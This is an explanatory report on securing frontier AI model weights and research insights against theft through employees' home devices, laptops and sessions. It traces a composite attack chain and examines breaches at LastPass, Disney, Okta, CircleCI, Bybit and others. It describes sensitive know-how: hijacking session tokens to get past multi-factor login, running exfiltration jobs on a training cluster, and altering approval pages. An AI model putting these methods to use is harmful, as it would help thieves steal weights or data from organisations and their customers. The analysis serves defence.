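# Employee home devices and remote work in the protection of frontier AI models

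## Model weights and how staff reach them

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. It is stored as a set of very large files of numbers, called the model weights. The developer produces these numbers through training, in which software runs the model on an enormous body of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private. Customers send questions and receive answers over the internet, without access to the files.

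The companies' own researchers need to access the files, or at least run programs that do, and they do not always work in a guarded building. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says that AI research can now take place in settings such as homes, coworking spaces, conference venues and travel, where physical security is weaker than in a controlled facility. An attacker who wants the weights can target the data centre or the people who already have access.

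### Why one copy is enough

A model's weights are portable files that hold the result of nearly everything its developer spent on it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the files avoids that cost and needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the plan by which the weights fit together. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per 750 words or so of text, and a competent thief may be able to work out the architecture from the files.

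After a theft, the developer still has its own copy of the weights, so nothing looks missing. It cannot cancel stolen weights as it would a stolen password. It also cannot monitor what the thief does with the model, switch it off, or stop the thief from passing on copies, so preventing the first unauthorized copy matters more than it does for most company data.

Laboratories also have secret algorithmic insights. These are techniques or design ideas that improve AI systems, and they are often short enough to write on a page. The attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a published example. Such insights are very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A thief would still need chips, data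 and engineers to turn a stolen insight into a working model, but could then apply it to every model they built afterwards.

Weights and insights need different protection because they are kept in different places. An employer can require that weights stay on servers and never on a laptop, and can watch for terabytes leaving its network. Insights are in code, chat messages, slides and people's heads. Participants in a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ran said that an idea like the attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call. Limits on data transfer would not stop that. A thief who wants weights can use a researcher's laptop to reach the servers, but the insights may be on the laptop itself.

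### From a home laptop to the training cluster

Suppose a researcher working from home is trying to find out why an overnight training run went wrong. Laboratories differ in the details, so what follows is a composite of common arrangements.

An employee working from home connects her work laptop to the home Wi-Fi. The router is a personal device, meaning a computer, phone or router that the employee owns and the employer does not administer, and it also serves the household's other devices. An intruder who controls the router can see which servers the laptop contacts, when, and how much data passes. The intruder can also direct the laptop to a fake website or probe it for unpatched flaws. However, the intruder cannot easily read the work itself, because the laptop encrypts its traffic before sending it, usually inside a virtual private network (VPN), which is an encrypted tunnel to the employer's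 systems. The browser also warns the employee if a fake site cannot present the right certificate. Control of the router alone therefore gives an intruder little more than a good position from which to attack the laptop.

The researcher's laptop is far more useful to an intruder. At a large laboratory it will normally be a managed device, which means the employer owns or administers it and controls its settings and software centrally. A stricter employer may issue a dedicated device, a managed device used only for sensitive work, with no email, general browsing or personal use. Malware running under the researcher's account can read whatever she can, including source code and internal chat, and can record what she types. A common type, the infostealer, collects saved passwords, login data and files in one sweep and sends them to its operator. An intruder who wants only research insights may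 need nothing more. Disk encryption protects a lost laptop, but it doesn't stop this malware because the disk is unlocked while she works. The remaining obstacles are the employer's security software, which may detect the malware, and the fact that the weights are stored elsewhere.

Her other computers count too. RAND traces the breach of the password manager LastPass to an out-of-date media program on an employee's personal machine.

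Next she logs in. Most companies use single sign-on, one company login that opens many services, so that the security team has only one login to protect. Anyone who gets through it can reach the source code, the chat and the computing cluster, so employers add multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, such as a code or a physical key. An intruder who has only her password can't log in.

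If an employee's second factor is a six-digit code and she types it into a convincing fake login page, the attacker can relay it to the real page within seconds and get in. A physical security key resists this attack because its cryptographic reply is tied to the address of the website that requested it, so a reply meant for the fake site does not work on the real one.

Once the researcher logs in, she has a remote session, a logged-in connection from outside the office to her employer's systems. Her browser keeps a session token, a piece of data that it sends with each request to show that she has already logged in. Command-line tools keep similar credentials in ordinary files. A thief who copies the token into another browser may need neither her password nor her physical key. Employers can make tokens expire quickly, require a fresh login before sensitive actions, or bind the token to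 a secret inside the laptop's hardware so that it fails on any other machine. Binding protects against a copied token but does much less against malware that stays on the laptop and works through her session.

When an employee opens the training code to look for a fault, an intruder with her access can read the laboratory's unpublished techniques, and probably also the configuration files that show where the weights are. Permission to change the code is more dangerous, because colleagues will later run the altered version with their own access rights. The usual safeguard is multi-party authorisation, which requires at least one other person to approve a sensitive action. This protects against bad changes but does not stop an intruder from reading the code.

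After finding the fault, the researcher submits a new run. A training cluster consists of thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, and researchers start programs on them through a job scheduler. The scheduler takes a request stating which program to run, on how many chips and for how long, then finds free machines and starts the program there with the researcher's permissions. Anyone who controls her session can also submit jobs, so an intruder who has taken over her laptop at home can run code in the cluster that holds the weights. Whether the intruder gets any further depends on which models her account may open, whether machines in the cluster can send data to the outside internet, and whether anybody checks unusual jobs.

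The job then loads a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, from storage. Encrypting the stored files does little to protect them if the storage system decrypts them for any account with read permission. In 2024 such permission was a normal part of research. RAND noted that popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings give the user full access to the weights.

The size of model weights offers some protection. Uploading a terabyte from a house with a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours, which gives a security team time to notice. But a thief doesn't need to route the files through the house. A job on the cluster could send them straight to a rented server, and at 10 gigabits per second a terabyte would take less than 15 minutes. Egress limits are meant to restrict such transfers by capping how much data can leave a system or device in a given time.

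Specialists have tended to focus on securing the hardware that stores and runs the weights. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society what mattered most. Confidential computing, which shields weights inside protected hardware even while a model is running, ranked fourth, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for holding weights ranked eighth. Nothing in the top ten deals specifically with staff laptops or remote work. That ranking makes sense if the aim is a system in which a compromised laptop no longer gives access to the weights. It is less useful to a laboratory whose researchers can currently read whole checkpoints, or to one worried about the theft of research insights.

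### The five security levels

How much of this chain a laboratory has to defend depends on the attacker. RAND sorts protection into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and defines each by the strongest attacker it is likely to stop. It bases each level on a rough estimate of that attacker's people, time and money.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
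| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every target at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but real access |
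| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

The levels are cumulative, but SL5 is defined more tentatively than the levels below it, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop such an operation. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about each higher level. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

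RAND's scale already includes "stringent remote work policies" at SL2, the level meant to stop a lone professional attacker with $10,000. Its examples are bans on personal use of work devices, on sharing devices or logins, and on connecting over unprotected Wi-Fi. A laboratory that lets staff work on sensitive systems from any computer and any network therefore falls short of a fairly modest standard, well below the levels meant to stop foreign intelligence services.

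SL2's threat model excludes insiders, but an intruder working through a researcher's live session has much the same powers as an insider. RAND observes that SL3's measures against disloyal employees also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as employees or take over their devices. The remote-work rules at SL2 are meant to keep the intruder off the laptop. If they fail, the laboratory relies on SL3 controls, such as narrower access to the weights and an insider-risk programme. Such a programme consists of the staff, rules and monitoring an employer uses to find employees who steal data or are being used to steal it.

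### What is publicly known about thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft as of December 2025. No confirmed theft from a frontier developer appears to have become public between then and early December 2026.

In 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The leak count is compatible with the theft count if theft means a break-in, since a leak can begin with someone who received the files legitimately.

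The closest thing to an exception is a breach at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. In early October 2026, intruders used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customer accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the company later said the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. A Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *警惕AI資安風險*, interprets "incomplete models" as incomplete model weights, and adds that the company's first notice had reported no sign of access to customers' models. If that interpretation is right, the intruders reached partial weights by misusing a login, though at a hosting company rather than a frontier laboratory. Neither report explains how they got the credentials, so the breach cannot be attributed to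 a home computer or a remote worker.

A second breach at Fireworks that month resembles the job-scheduler step. The company said the attackers reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider and then ran an "unauthorized workload" on them (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

Distillation, which has had more publicity than weight theft, means training one model on another's answers without taking its weights. It requires a large number of questions but no break-in, so controls on employees' devices have no bearing on it. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

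*Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) relays a New York Times report that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and obtained details about the company's technologies. OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI; the hacker was not thought to have links to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, then wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024 and said that the memo was not the reason. Morris does not say how the hacker got in, so the incident is no evidence either way about home working. It does show that a messaging system separate from weight storage can hold material worth stealing.

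The intrusion became public only in July 2024, when a newspaper reported it about fifteen months after staff heard of it. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. The lack of confirmed weight thefts is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

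## Break-ins that began on a personal computer, account or home network

No public post-mortem traces a theft from a frontier AI laboratory to an employee's home. Organisations in other fields have had such break-ins, and some were protecting secrets much as a laboratory protects its weights. The best-documented case is LastPass, a password company where only four engineers had access to one of the keys to the customer backups.

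### LastPass, 2022: a home desktop and the keys to the backups

LastPass sells a password manager, a program that keeps a customer's passwords in an encrypted file called a vault, which opens with one master password. In 2022 an intruder copied backups of customers' vaults that the company stored in Amazon's cloud. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later fined the company's British arm £1.2 million. The ICO's *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025) is the most detailed account of the breach, though it rests largely on what LastPass told the regulator.

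A thief who wanted the backups needed three secrets. The first was the storage key that encrypted them, which LastPass kept in encrypted form in a source code repository. The other two were not in the repository. One was the key that decrypted the storage key, which only the four engineers had, each in a company-issued LastPass vault. The other was an access key, which works like a login to the Amazon storage.

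An intruder got into LastPass's repositories by taking over a developer's company MacBook. On 11 August 2022, an automatic Amazon alert showed the developer's account trying commands it had no permission to use. The intruder had used the developer's own multi-factor login to enter the development systems and copied 14 of roughly 200 repositories. The copied files included the encrypted storage key. LastPass never found out how the intruder got onto the laptop.

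The next day, as LastPass opened its formal investigation, an intruder broke into the home desktop of one of the four engineers. The engineer's version of Plex, a program for streaming films and music from one's own computer, had a publicly known flaw, which the intruder used to install a keylogger, malware that records typing. LastPass's chief executive wrote in *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* (Toubba, 2023) that information from the first theft had helped the intruder identify targets. The intruder probably targeted this engineer because of the key. The ICO is more cautious than Toubba about who was involved, and notes that it has no evidence confirming that the same person or group carried out both thefts.

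LastPass required remote staff to use a company laptop, the company's VPN software and multi-factor authentication to reach its internal network. But employees could open a company password vault over the internet from any computer, and this engineer did so from the home desktop. LastPass also encouraged staff to link the company vault to a free personal one, after which the same master password opened both. The keylogger could record that password when the engineer typed it.

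The password alone should not have worked on the intruder's own machine, because LastPass also asked for a one-time code. IT Business' *Senior LastPass developer's home computer hacked* quotes the company's explanation that the malware captured the password after the engineer had passed the multi-factor check. According to the ICO, the intruder also copied a trusted-device cookie, a small file showing that a browser has already passed the multi-factor check, and used it to skip the code.

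The engineer's vault contained both the decryption key and the Amazon access key. With the storage key from the first theft, the intruder now had all three secrets. LastPass had replaced its access keys between 16 and 18 August as a precaution. This did little good because the intruder could still open the engineer's vault, and exported its contents, evidently including the new keys, on 20 August.

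According to the ICO, Amazon's logs show copying from 19 August to 22 September. The blog post *LastPass breach update* (2023) quotes a LastPass document that gives a narrower period, 8 to 22 September, for five sections of the vault database. LastPass dated the intruder's overall activity around the cloud storage from 12 August to 26 October.

Toubba's list of the stolen data includes backups of all customer vaults. In the UK alone, the ICO counted 1,631,410 people whose email addresses were taken in readable form and 1,216,107 whose encrypted vault contents were taken. The website addresses saved in the vaults were also readable. The ICO said in *Password manager provider fined* (2025) that it had found no evidence that the hacker could decrypt the stored passwords. However, that protection depends on each customer's master password, and a thief with a copy of the vault can keep guessing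 for years. According to *LastPass breach update*, the company had left some old accounts on settings that make each guess take far less computation. A laboratory would have even less protection if a thief copied model weights through a job that had already decrypted them.

Nobody at LastPass noticed for two months. The intruder used valid credentials and imitated the engineer's normal activity. On 15 October, 23 days after the copying ended, Amazon's monitoring raised an alert because the intruder had tried something unusual for that account. LastPass's security desk could not tell whether the activity was legitimate, so it followed procedure and emailed a list of cloud engineers. LastPass had recently separated from a sister company, GoTo, and all but one of the engineers on the list still worked for GoTo. The recipients were unsure whose job it was to investigate. LastPass's security team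 learned of the alert on 2 November.

In his March 2023 statement, Toubba blamed "vulnerable third-party software" without naming it. Around the same time, an anonymous source told the technology site Ars Technica that the software was Plex. LastPass then confirmed this to the site's reporter and added that the engineer's version was old and unpatched and that the attack had not used a previously unknown flaw. *LastPass breach update* records the exchange and also relays a PCMag report that Plex had traced the attack to a flaw from 2020, which would mean that the intruder already had administrator access to the media server. The ICO cites the same flaw. How the intruder got that access remains unexplained, and in March 2023 LastPass still did not know who the intruder was.

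The control most likely to have stopped the attack is a technical check that opens company vaults only on managed devices. With that check, the engineer could not have used the company vault on the home desktop. The keylogger might still have captured the master password through the linked personal vault, but the intruder's own machine would have failed the check even with the right password and cookie. The ICO similarly found that such a restriction would have "significantly reduced, albeit not completely eliminated" the risk, and pointed out that the developer in the first theft had been using a company laptop.

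The ICO expected less from unlinking the two vaults. With separate passwords, the intruder would have had to stay undetected until the engineer next opened the company vault at home, possibly the same evening. Keeping the decryption key and the access key in different people's vaults would probably have helped more, because the intruder would have needed to compromise a second engineer.

A laboratory can repeat LastPass's mistake without noticing if it restricts the training cluster to managed laptops but lets staff open the company password manager, or the single sign-on admin page, from any device.

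### Disney, 2024: a free art program

The LastPass intruder seems to have chosen the engineer, whereas Ryan Kramer, a Californian in his mid-twenties, offered malicious software to anyone who would download it. In early 2024 he posted a free program on GitHub, where developers share code, and on other sites. He advertised it as a tool for making AI art, but it also gave him access to the computers of people who installed it. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee's Computer*, a Disney employee downloaded it to a personal computer, and so did at least two other people. Nothing in the prosecutors' account suggests that Kramer had set out to attack Disney.

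The employee kept personal and work logins together in a password manager. The Wall Street Journal's *A Disney Worker Downloaded an AI Tool* (2025) reports that Kramer got into the password manager and also took session cookies, which are session tokens kept by the browser. The password manager account had no second factor, and the employee used it to supply the second-factor codes for his other accounts. A single theft therefore yielded both his passwords and the codes meant to protect those accounts if the passwords were stolen.

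Kramer used these credentials to enter Disney's Slack, the company's internal chat, and in May 2024 he downloaded about 1.1 terabytes from thousands of channels. According to the Journal, the data included more than 44 million messages, private customer information, employees' passport numbers, and revenue figures for theme parks and streaming. The download was comparable in size to a large model's weights, and Disney apparently did not notice it. Slack is an outside service, so a cap on data leaving Disney's own network would probably not have detected the download.

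The employee learned of the breach on 11 July, when a stranger on the chat service Discord mentioned the employee's lunch with colleagues a few days before. He called Disney's incident team, which confirmed that somebody had got into his Slack account, saw nothing suspicious on his company laptop and told him to check his own devices. His antivirus program had found nothing on his home computer, but a second program found the malware almost immediately. Kramer published the files the next day.

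The sources differ on how long Kramer had access. The Journal dates the download of the fake art program to February 2024 and says the hacker was on the computer for five months. The plea agreement dates the download to April or May, and is probably the better source because Kramer accepted its account of the facts. In either version, there were weeks when an alert about bulk downloads could have been useful. A federal judge sentenced Kramer to one year and three months in prison on 15 May 2026, according to Hoodline's *Santa Clarita Man Sentenced For Disney Slack Hack* (2026).

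Disney fired the employee eleven days after the ordeal began. The company said it had examined his work laptop and found pornographic material, which he denies accessing. Whoever is right, the firing may make other employees who discover malware at home hesitate to call the incident team. Disney learned of this break-in through the employee's own call.

A physical security key on the Slack login would have stopped an intruder who had only the password and a code, but not one with a copied session cookie. Restricting Slack to managed devices stops both, provided that the server keeps checking the device after login. This matters to AI laboratories because their researchers discuss unpublished techniques in chat. The hacker who got into OpenAI's messaging systems in 2023 stole details of its technology.

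### Okta, 2023: a work password in a private Google account

Company-managed laptops can also leak passwords. In autumn 2023 an intruder got into the customer support system of Okta, which sells single sign-on to other companies. Customers with a technical problem could send the support team a recording of their browser traffic. Some of these recordings contained live session tokens, which could give an intruder a way into the customers' own systems.

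In *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, Bradbury (2023), Okta's chief security officer, describes how the intruder probably got in. An employee had signed in to Chrome on an Okta laptop with a personal Google profile, and the login for a service account (an account meant for software rather than a person) was saved in that Google account. Okta concluded that the intruder most likely got the login by compromising either the Google account or one of the employee's personal devices. Bradbury does not say which and offers no forensic evidence for either, so the first step of the break-in is an inference.

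The intruder had access from 28 September to 17 October and reached files belonging to 134 Okta customers. The intruder used tokens in those files to take over sessions at five of the customers. At the end of November, Okta corrected its earlier statement, saying the intruder had also taken the names and email addresses of all users of its support system (Krebs on Security, 2023). Some US government customers were not affected because they used a separate system.

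Customers noticed the breach before Okta did. On 29 September, one day after the access began, the password company 1Password reported suspicious activity. Okta suspected that 1Password had fallen victim to malware or phishing. BeyondTrust, a security company, made a similar report on 2 October. Okta's investigators missed the evidence in their own logs for 14 days. They were searching for files opened from within a customer's case, but the intruder had opened files from the general file list, which the support system recorded as a different type of event. On 13 October BeyondTrust gave Okta a suspicious internet address, which led Okta to the service account. Okta disabled the account on 17 October.

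Okta later introduced a browser setting that blocks personal profiles on company laptops, which would probably have prevented this break-in. The setting is easy to apply. An employee could still type the same password into a phone, but that takes a deliberate act, whereas a browser can save a password after one careless click. Okta also began to tie administrators' session tokens to their network location, so administrators must log in again when their network changes.

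### Nghia Pho: files carried home from the NSA

Nghia Pho was a developer in Tailored Access Operations, a unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that collects intelligence from foreign computer networks. From 2010 to March 2015 he took top-secret material, on paper and in digital form, to his house in Maryland, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Over 5 Years in Federal Prison*. He held high-level clearances, had been trained to handle classified files, and had signed numerous non-disclosure agreements. In 2018 he was sentenced to 66 months in prison. He said at his sentencing that he had wanted to work from home and was trying to earn a promotion before he retired, according to Associated Press' *Md. ex-NSA worker sentenced for taking secret documents home* (2018).

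It is less certain whether anybody stole the files from his house. In October 2017 the Wall Street Journal alleged that someone had used antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky to take classified data from an NSA employee's home computer. Kaspersky replied in its *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident* that its software had flagged what appeared to be variants of an advanced hacking group's malware on an American user's computer, and that the user seemed to have later installed a pirated copy of Microsoft Office. Vice's *Internal Kaspersky Investigation Says NSA Worker's Computer Was Infested with Malware* adds that Kaspersky found a backdoor and at least 120 other malicious files on the machine.

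Kaspersky admitted that its software had uploaded an archive containing what looked like source code for NSA hacking tools. It said that an analyst deleted the archive on the chief executive's orders and that nobody passed it on. But Kaspersky has an obvious interest in this version, and The Intercept's *NSA Worker's Software Piracy May Have Exposed Him to Russian Spies* (2017) notes that the company does not say the computer belonged to the NSA worker. The prosecutors' announcement of Pho's sentence mentions neither Kaspersky nor a theft, but it does say that his conduct forced the NSA to abandon important initiatives. An agency that cannot rule out a theft may have to act as if one had happened, and a laboratory that found a copy of its weights on an employee's home computer would be in the same position.

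The announcement does not explain how the NSA discovered the removals. Packet Storm's *NSA Employee Gets 66 Months After Bringing Home Hacking Tools* attributes the discovery to an internal sweep after a group called the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools in 2016. The article is a weak source for this claim, but if it is right, the agency discovered the removals more than a year after they stopped.

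Only a control at the workplace could have prevented this. Blocking copies to removable drives would have stopped Pho from taking the digital files, and searches at the exit might have found the paper documents. The NSA already had rules, training and signed promises, but Pho ignored them for about five years, by his own account to get more work done. A laboratory that makes its best researchers come to the office for sensitive work should expect a few of them to be tempted to take it home for the same reason, and a pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte of files.

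### What a hijacked home router can do

No published account of these cases attributes the break-in to the employee's router, although Computer Weekly reports that LastPass later helped its engineer secure the home network and equipment. State hackers also break into home routers, but often for reasons that have little to do with the owner's data.

In January 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had removed malware from hundreds of American home and small-office routers, most of them old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received updates. Chinese state hackers had been relaying their traffic through these routers so that attacks on American infrastructure seemed to come from ordinary domestic addresses. The following month the FBI, the NSA and allied agencies reported in an advisory that Russian military intelligence had been using hijacked Ubiquiti routers to relay traffic,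 collect stolen login details and host fake login pages.

Many companies judge a login partly by where it comes from, and relaying can hide its true origin. An intruder who controls an employee's router and has copied the employee's session token can send the token from the employee's home IP address, and a network location check like Okta's would probably not flag it. A token bound to a secret in the laptop's hardware would still fail on the intruder's machine.

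An intruder who controls the router cannot read the employee's traffic because the laptop and the server at the other end agree on temporary keys that the router never has. The intruder can block or record the traffic but cannot change it undetected. If the company's VPN carries all of the laptop's traffic, the intruder can see little more than a single tunnel and the amount of data in it.

The intruder can also tamper with name lookups, the requests a laptop makes to turn a web address into a numerical one, and so send the employee to the wrong server. That server cannot produce the real site's certificate, so the attack fails unless the employee clicks past the browser's warning or the software does not check certificates properly. Some older protocols are weaker. For example, the intruder can get a Windows computer to send a scrambled proof of its user's password to a server posing as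 a file store. The 2024 advisory describes Russian hackers collecting such proofs on hijacked routers.

An intruder who controls the router is also on the same network as every other device in the house. An unpatched family desktop is usually an easier target than an encrypted connection, and if the employee opens work accounts on it, the intruder can get into them without breaking the encryption. Home computers therefore deserve attention first, though employers also have good reason to get staff routers updated or replaced.

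### The shared pattern and the missing cases

At LastPass and Disney, and probably at Okta, a work secret was exposed on a computer or account that the employer did not administer. An intruder then used the secret to get into the company's systems. Because the intruder looked like an employee or company software, ordinary access controls had no basis for blocking the access. Pho also moved secrets to a place his employer did not control, but nobody has shown in court that an outsider exploited this.

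The table estimates how four controls would have fared if the employer had enforced them in software.

| Control | LastPass (home desktop) | Disney | Okta | Pho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company systems accept only managed devices | Probably stops the theft, if the rule covers password vaults | Probably stops it, if the server also checks live sessions | Stops it only if the rule covers service accounts | No effect |
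| Physical security key at login | Stops it only if no trusted-device cookie can replace the key | Stops a stolen password but not a copied cookie | Little effect, since software cannot touch a key | No effect |
| No personal accounts on work laptops | No effect | No effect | Probably stops it | No effect |
| Limits on bulk copying | Could reduce the loss | Could reduce the loss, if Slack enforces them | Little effect, since a small file can hold a valuable token | Could stop digital copies but not paper |

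Restricting access to managed devices does best in these cases, but the comparison favours it because the cases were selected for involving personal devices, accounts or homes. They also cannot show what share of all break-ins start this way. The Wall Street Journal cites a figure from Mandiant, Google's investigations unit, that stolen credentials played a part in nearly 40% of financially motivated intrusions in 2024, about twice the share in 2022. Stolen logins are therefore a common route, but the figure does not separate home computers from office ones, and it excludes espionage.

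Evidence of attacks on home computers may also survive better. Investigators reconstructed the attack on the LastPass engineer's home desktop in some detail, but they could not determine how the company MacBook was compromised, partly because the intruder had hidden evidence of the attack. A count of attacks with known causes would therefore include the one on the desktop but not the one on the MacBook.

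These breaches came to light in ways that might not apply to the theft of a laboratory's model weights. LastPass had to notify a regulator because the backups contained personal data. Kramer published the Slack files he stole from Disney, which might still not know about the theft if he had kept quiet. Okta's customers noticed suspicious activity and complained, and the US government prosecuted Pho. A spy could copy weights without taking customer data and would have no reason to publish them, and no customer would find an intruder in its account.

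Even when a breach becomes public, the company's early statements are a poor guide to the damage. On 15 September 2022, LastPass said it had no evidence of access to customer data in the first incident. That was correct, but according to the ICO's dates, an intruder was copying the customer backups that same week. Okta's root-cause report, published in early November 2023, put the number of affected customers at 134. Less than four weeks later, Okta had to add that names and email addresses had also been taken.

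The published cases therefore overrepresent intruders who were easy to detect or whose victims were legally required to disclose the breach. Kramer, who used a fake art program, would rank no higher than SL2 on RAND's scale, the level of a lone professional. A laboratory that expects intelligence services to attempt a break-in needs at least the controls that would have stopped him.

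## Break-ins through work laptops, software packages and live sessions

Accepting only managed devices would probably have prevented the thefts of LastPass's backups and Disney's chat messages. But malware can get onto managed devices too. The first intruder at LastPass in 2022 used a developer's company MacBook, and four months later another intruder used an engineer's laptop to steal customers' secrets from CircleCI.

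### CircleCI, 2022: a login copied after the second factor

CircleCI builds and tests other companies' software whenever their developers change it. To do this, it stores its customers' keys and access tokens for other services, so an intruder who gets into CircleCI can try to use them to get into customers' systems.

According to CircleCI (2023), malware got onto the engineer's laptop on 16 December 2022, and the company's antivirus software did not detect it. CircleCI does not explain how the malware got there, but the files it told customers to search for include a Mac disk image called PTX-Player, so the engineer may have installed what looked like an ordinary application.

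The engineer had logged in through single sign-on with a second factor. The malware copied the resulting session cookie, and the intruder used it from another location to pose as the engineer.

The engineer's job included creating access tokens for production systems, the live systems that serve customers, so the intruder could create them too. The intruder explored the systems on 19 December and copied customer data on 22 December, six days after the infection. CircleCI had encrypted the data in storage, but the intruder extracted the encryption keys from a running program. A program that uses encrypted data must hold the key, or the decrypted data, in memory while it works. This also applies to a program running an encrypted model, and an intruder may be able to read that memory unless the laboratory shields it with confidential computing.

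CircleCI learned of the break-in when a customer reported suspicious activity on 29 December, a week after the theft. By 4 January its investigators had traced the intrusion to the laptop. They cut off the engineer's access that day and, about two hours later, cut off nearly all other employees from production. When CircleCI published its report, fewer than five customers had told it of break-ins to their other systems. It could not check for itself how the intruder had used the stolen keys.

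The network addresses CircleCI published for the intruder belonged to hosting companies and VPN providers such as Mullvad. An employer whose staff all work in one office can refuse connections from such addresses. If staff connect from homes, hotels and airports, an unfamiliar address is much less suspicious. The employer can regain most of this protection by making every laptop connect through its own VPN and refusing sessions from anywhere else. The intruder would then have needed both the cookie and a way into the VPN.

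CircleCI limited what a stolen session could do by cutting the number of people with production access and requiring the rest to pass an extra login check before using it. An intruder with only a copied cookie would fail that check, but malware still on the laptop could use the access once the engineer had passed it. The company also did not blame the engineer and wrote that "a security incident is a systems failure". Staff who read that have less reason to hide an infection than staff at Disney, which fired the man who reported his.

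### Safe{Wallet} and Bybit, 2025: several approvers, one false page

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept part of its reserves in a wallet that required several employees to approve each transfer, a form of multi-party authorisation. Another company, Safe{Wallet}, supplied the approval software. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about 400,000 ether from the wallet, worth roughly $1.5 billion. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft up to that time.

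*Bit ByBit*, by the security company Elastic, which later re-enacted the attack, gives a chronology based on the investigators' findings. On 4 February a Safe developer ran a malicious Python program on a Mac, probably after someone using a false identity persuaded the developer to download it. The next day the intruders used the developer's session tokens to get into Safe's Amazon cloud account. It is unclear whether Safe administered the Mac, but the developer used it for Safe's cloud work.

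Safe gave essentially the same account in a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), saying that the attackers compromised a developer's laptop and hijacked Amazon session tokens to get past multi-factor authentication. Bybit announced that two outside firms had found no sign of a break-in on its own systems. Bybit had an obvious interest in blaming its supplier, but Safe's admission makes the announcement easier to believe.

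Safe made its staff repeat the multi-factor login every 12 hours, according to heise's *Billion-dollar coup*. A stolen token therefore worked for half a day at most, yet the intruders were active in the cloud account for about two weeks. They probably used malware on the developer's laptop to copy a new token after each login. Heise reports that the limit forced them to keep to the developer's working hours. This may also have helped to hide them, because Safe would expect to see activity from the developer at those times.

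The attackers tried to keep their access without the laptop by registering their own second-factor device under the developer's account. Elastic reports that Amazon's system rejected the request because the stolen tokens did not authorize that change. A laboratory's login system should also block this, since an intruder who can add a new phone or physical key no longer depends on malware that a scan might remove.

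The intruders then altered the web page on which Safe's customers reviewed and approved transfers. heise dates the change to 17 February and Elastic to 19 February, when an internet archive saved a copy of the altered page. The earlier date could be right, since the archive may have saved the page two days after the change. The new code did not affect most customers, but when Bybit prepared a transfer from the targeted wallet, the code replaced the transaction details. Bybit's staff approved what looked to them like a routine payment. The intruders removed the code on the day of the theft.

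Bybit's multi-party authorisation failed because every approver relied on the same web page. Another approver would have helped only if they had checked the transaction on a separate system. A laboratory that requires two people to approve a transfer of model weights has the same weakness if both read the request in a tool that the intruder can edit. The second approver needs to see what the storage system will do, using a machine and software that the first approver's account cannot change.

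Safe could also have stopped the theft earlier by requiring a second person to approve changes to the live page. The developer's exact permissions are not public, but the intruders evidently published their code using one person's access.

Investigators blamed a North Korean state group, a far more capable opponent than Ryan Kramer, who broke into Disney's Slack. But both break-ins began with a program that the victim chose to run.

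### OpenAI, May 2026: a poisoned package

Developers routinely download unfamiliar programs. Most modern software relies on packages, ready-made pieces of code that other people publish for free. Installing one package usually also installs the packages it depends on, which can include hundreds by authors the developer has never heard of. Malicious code in any of them can run with the developer's permissions.

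In May 2026, as part of a wider campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, attackers slipped malware into TanStack, a widely used set of packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that the malware reached two employee devices in the company's corporate environment and stole some credentials from a limited number of internal code repositories that the two employees could access.

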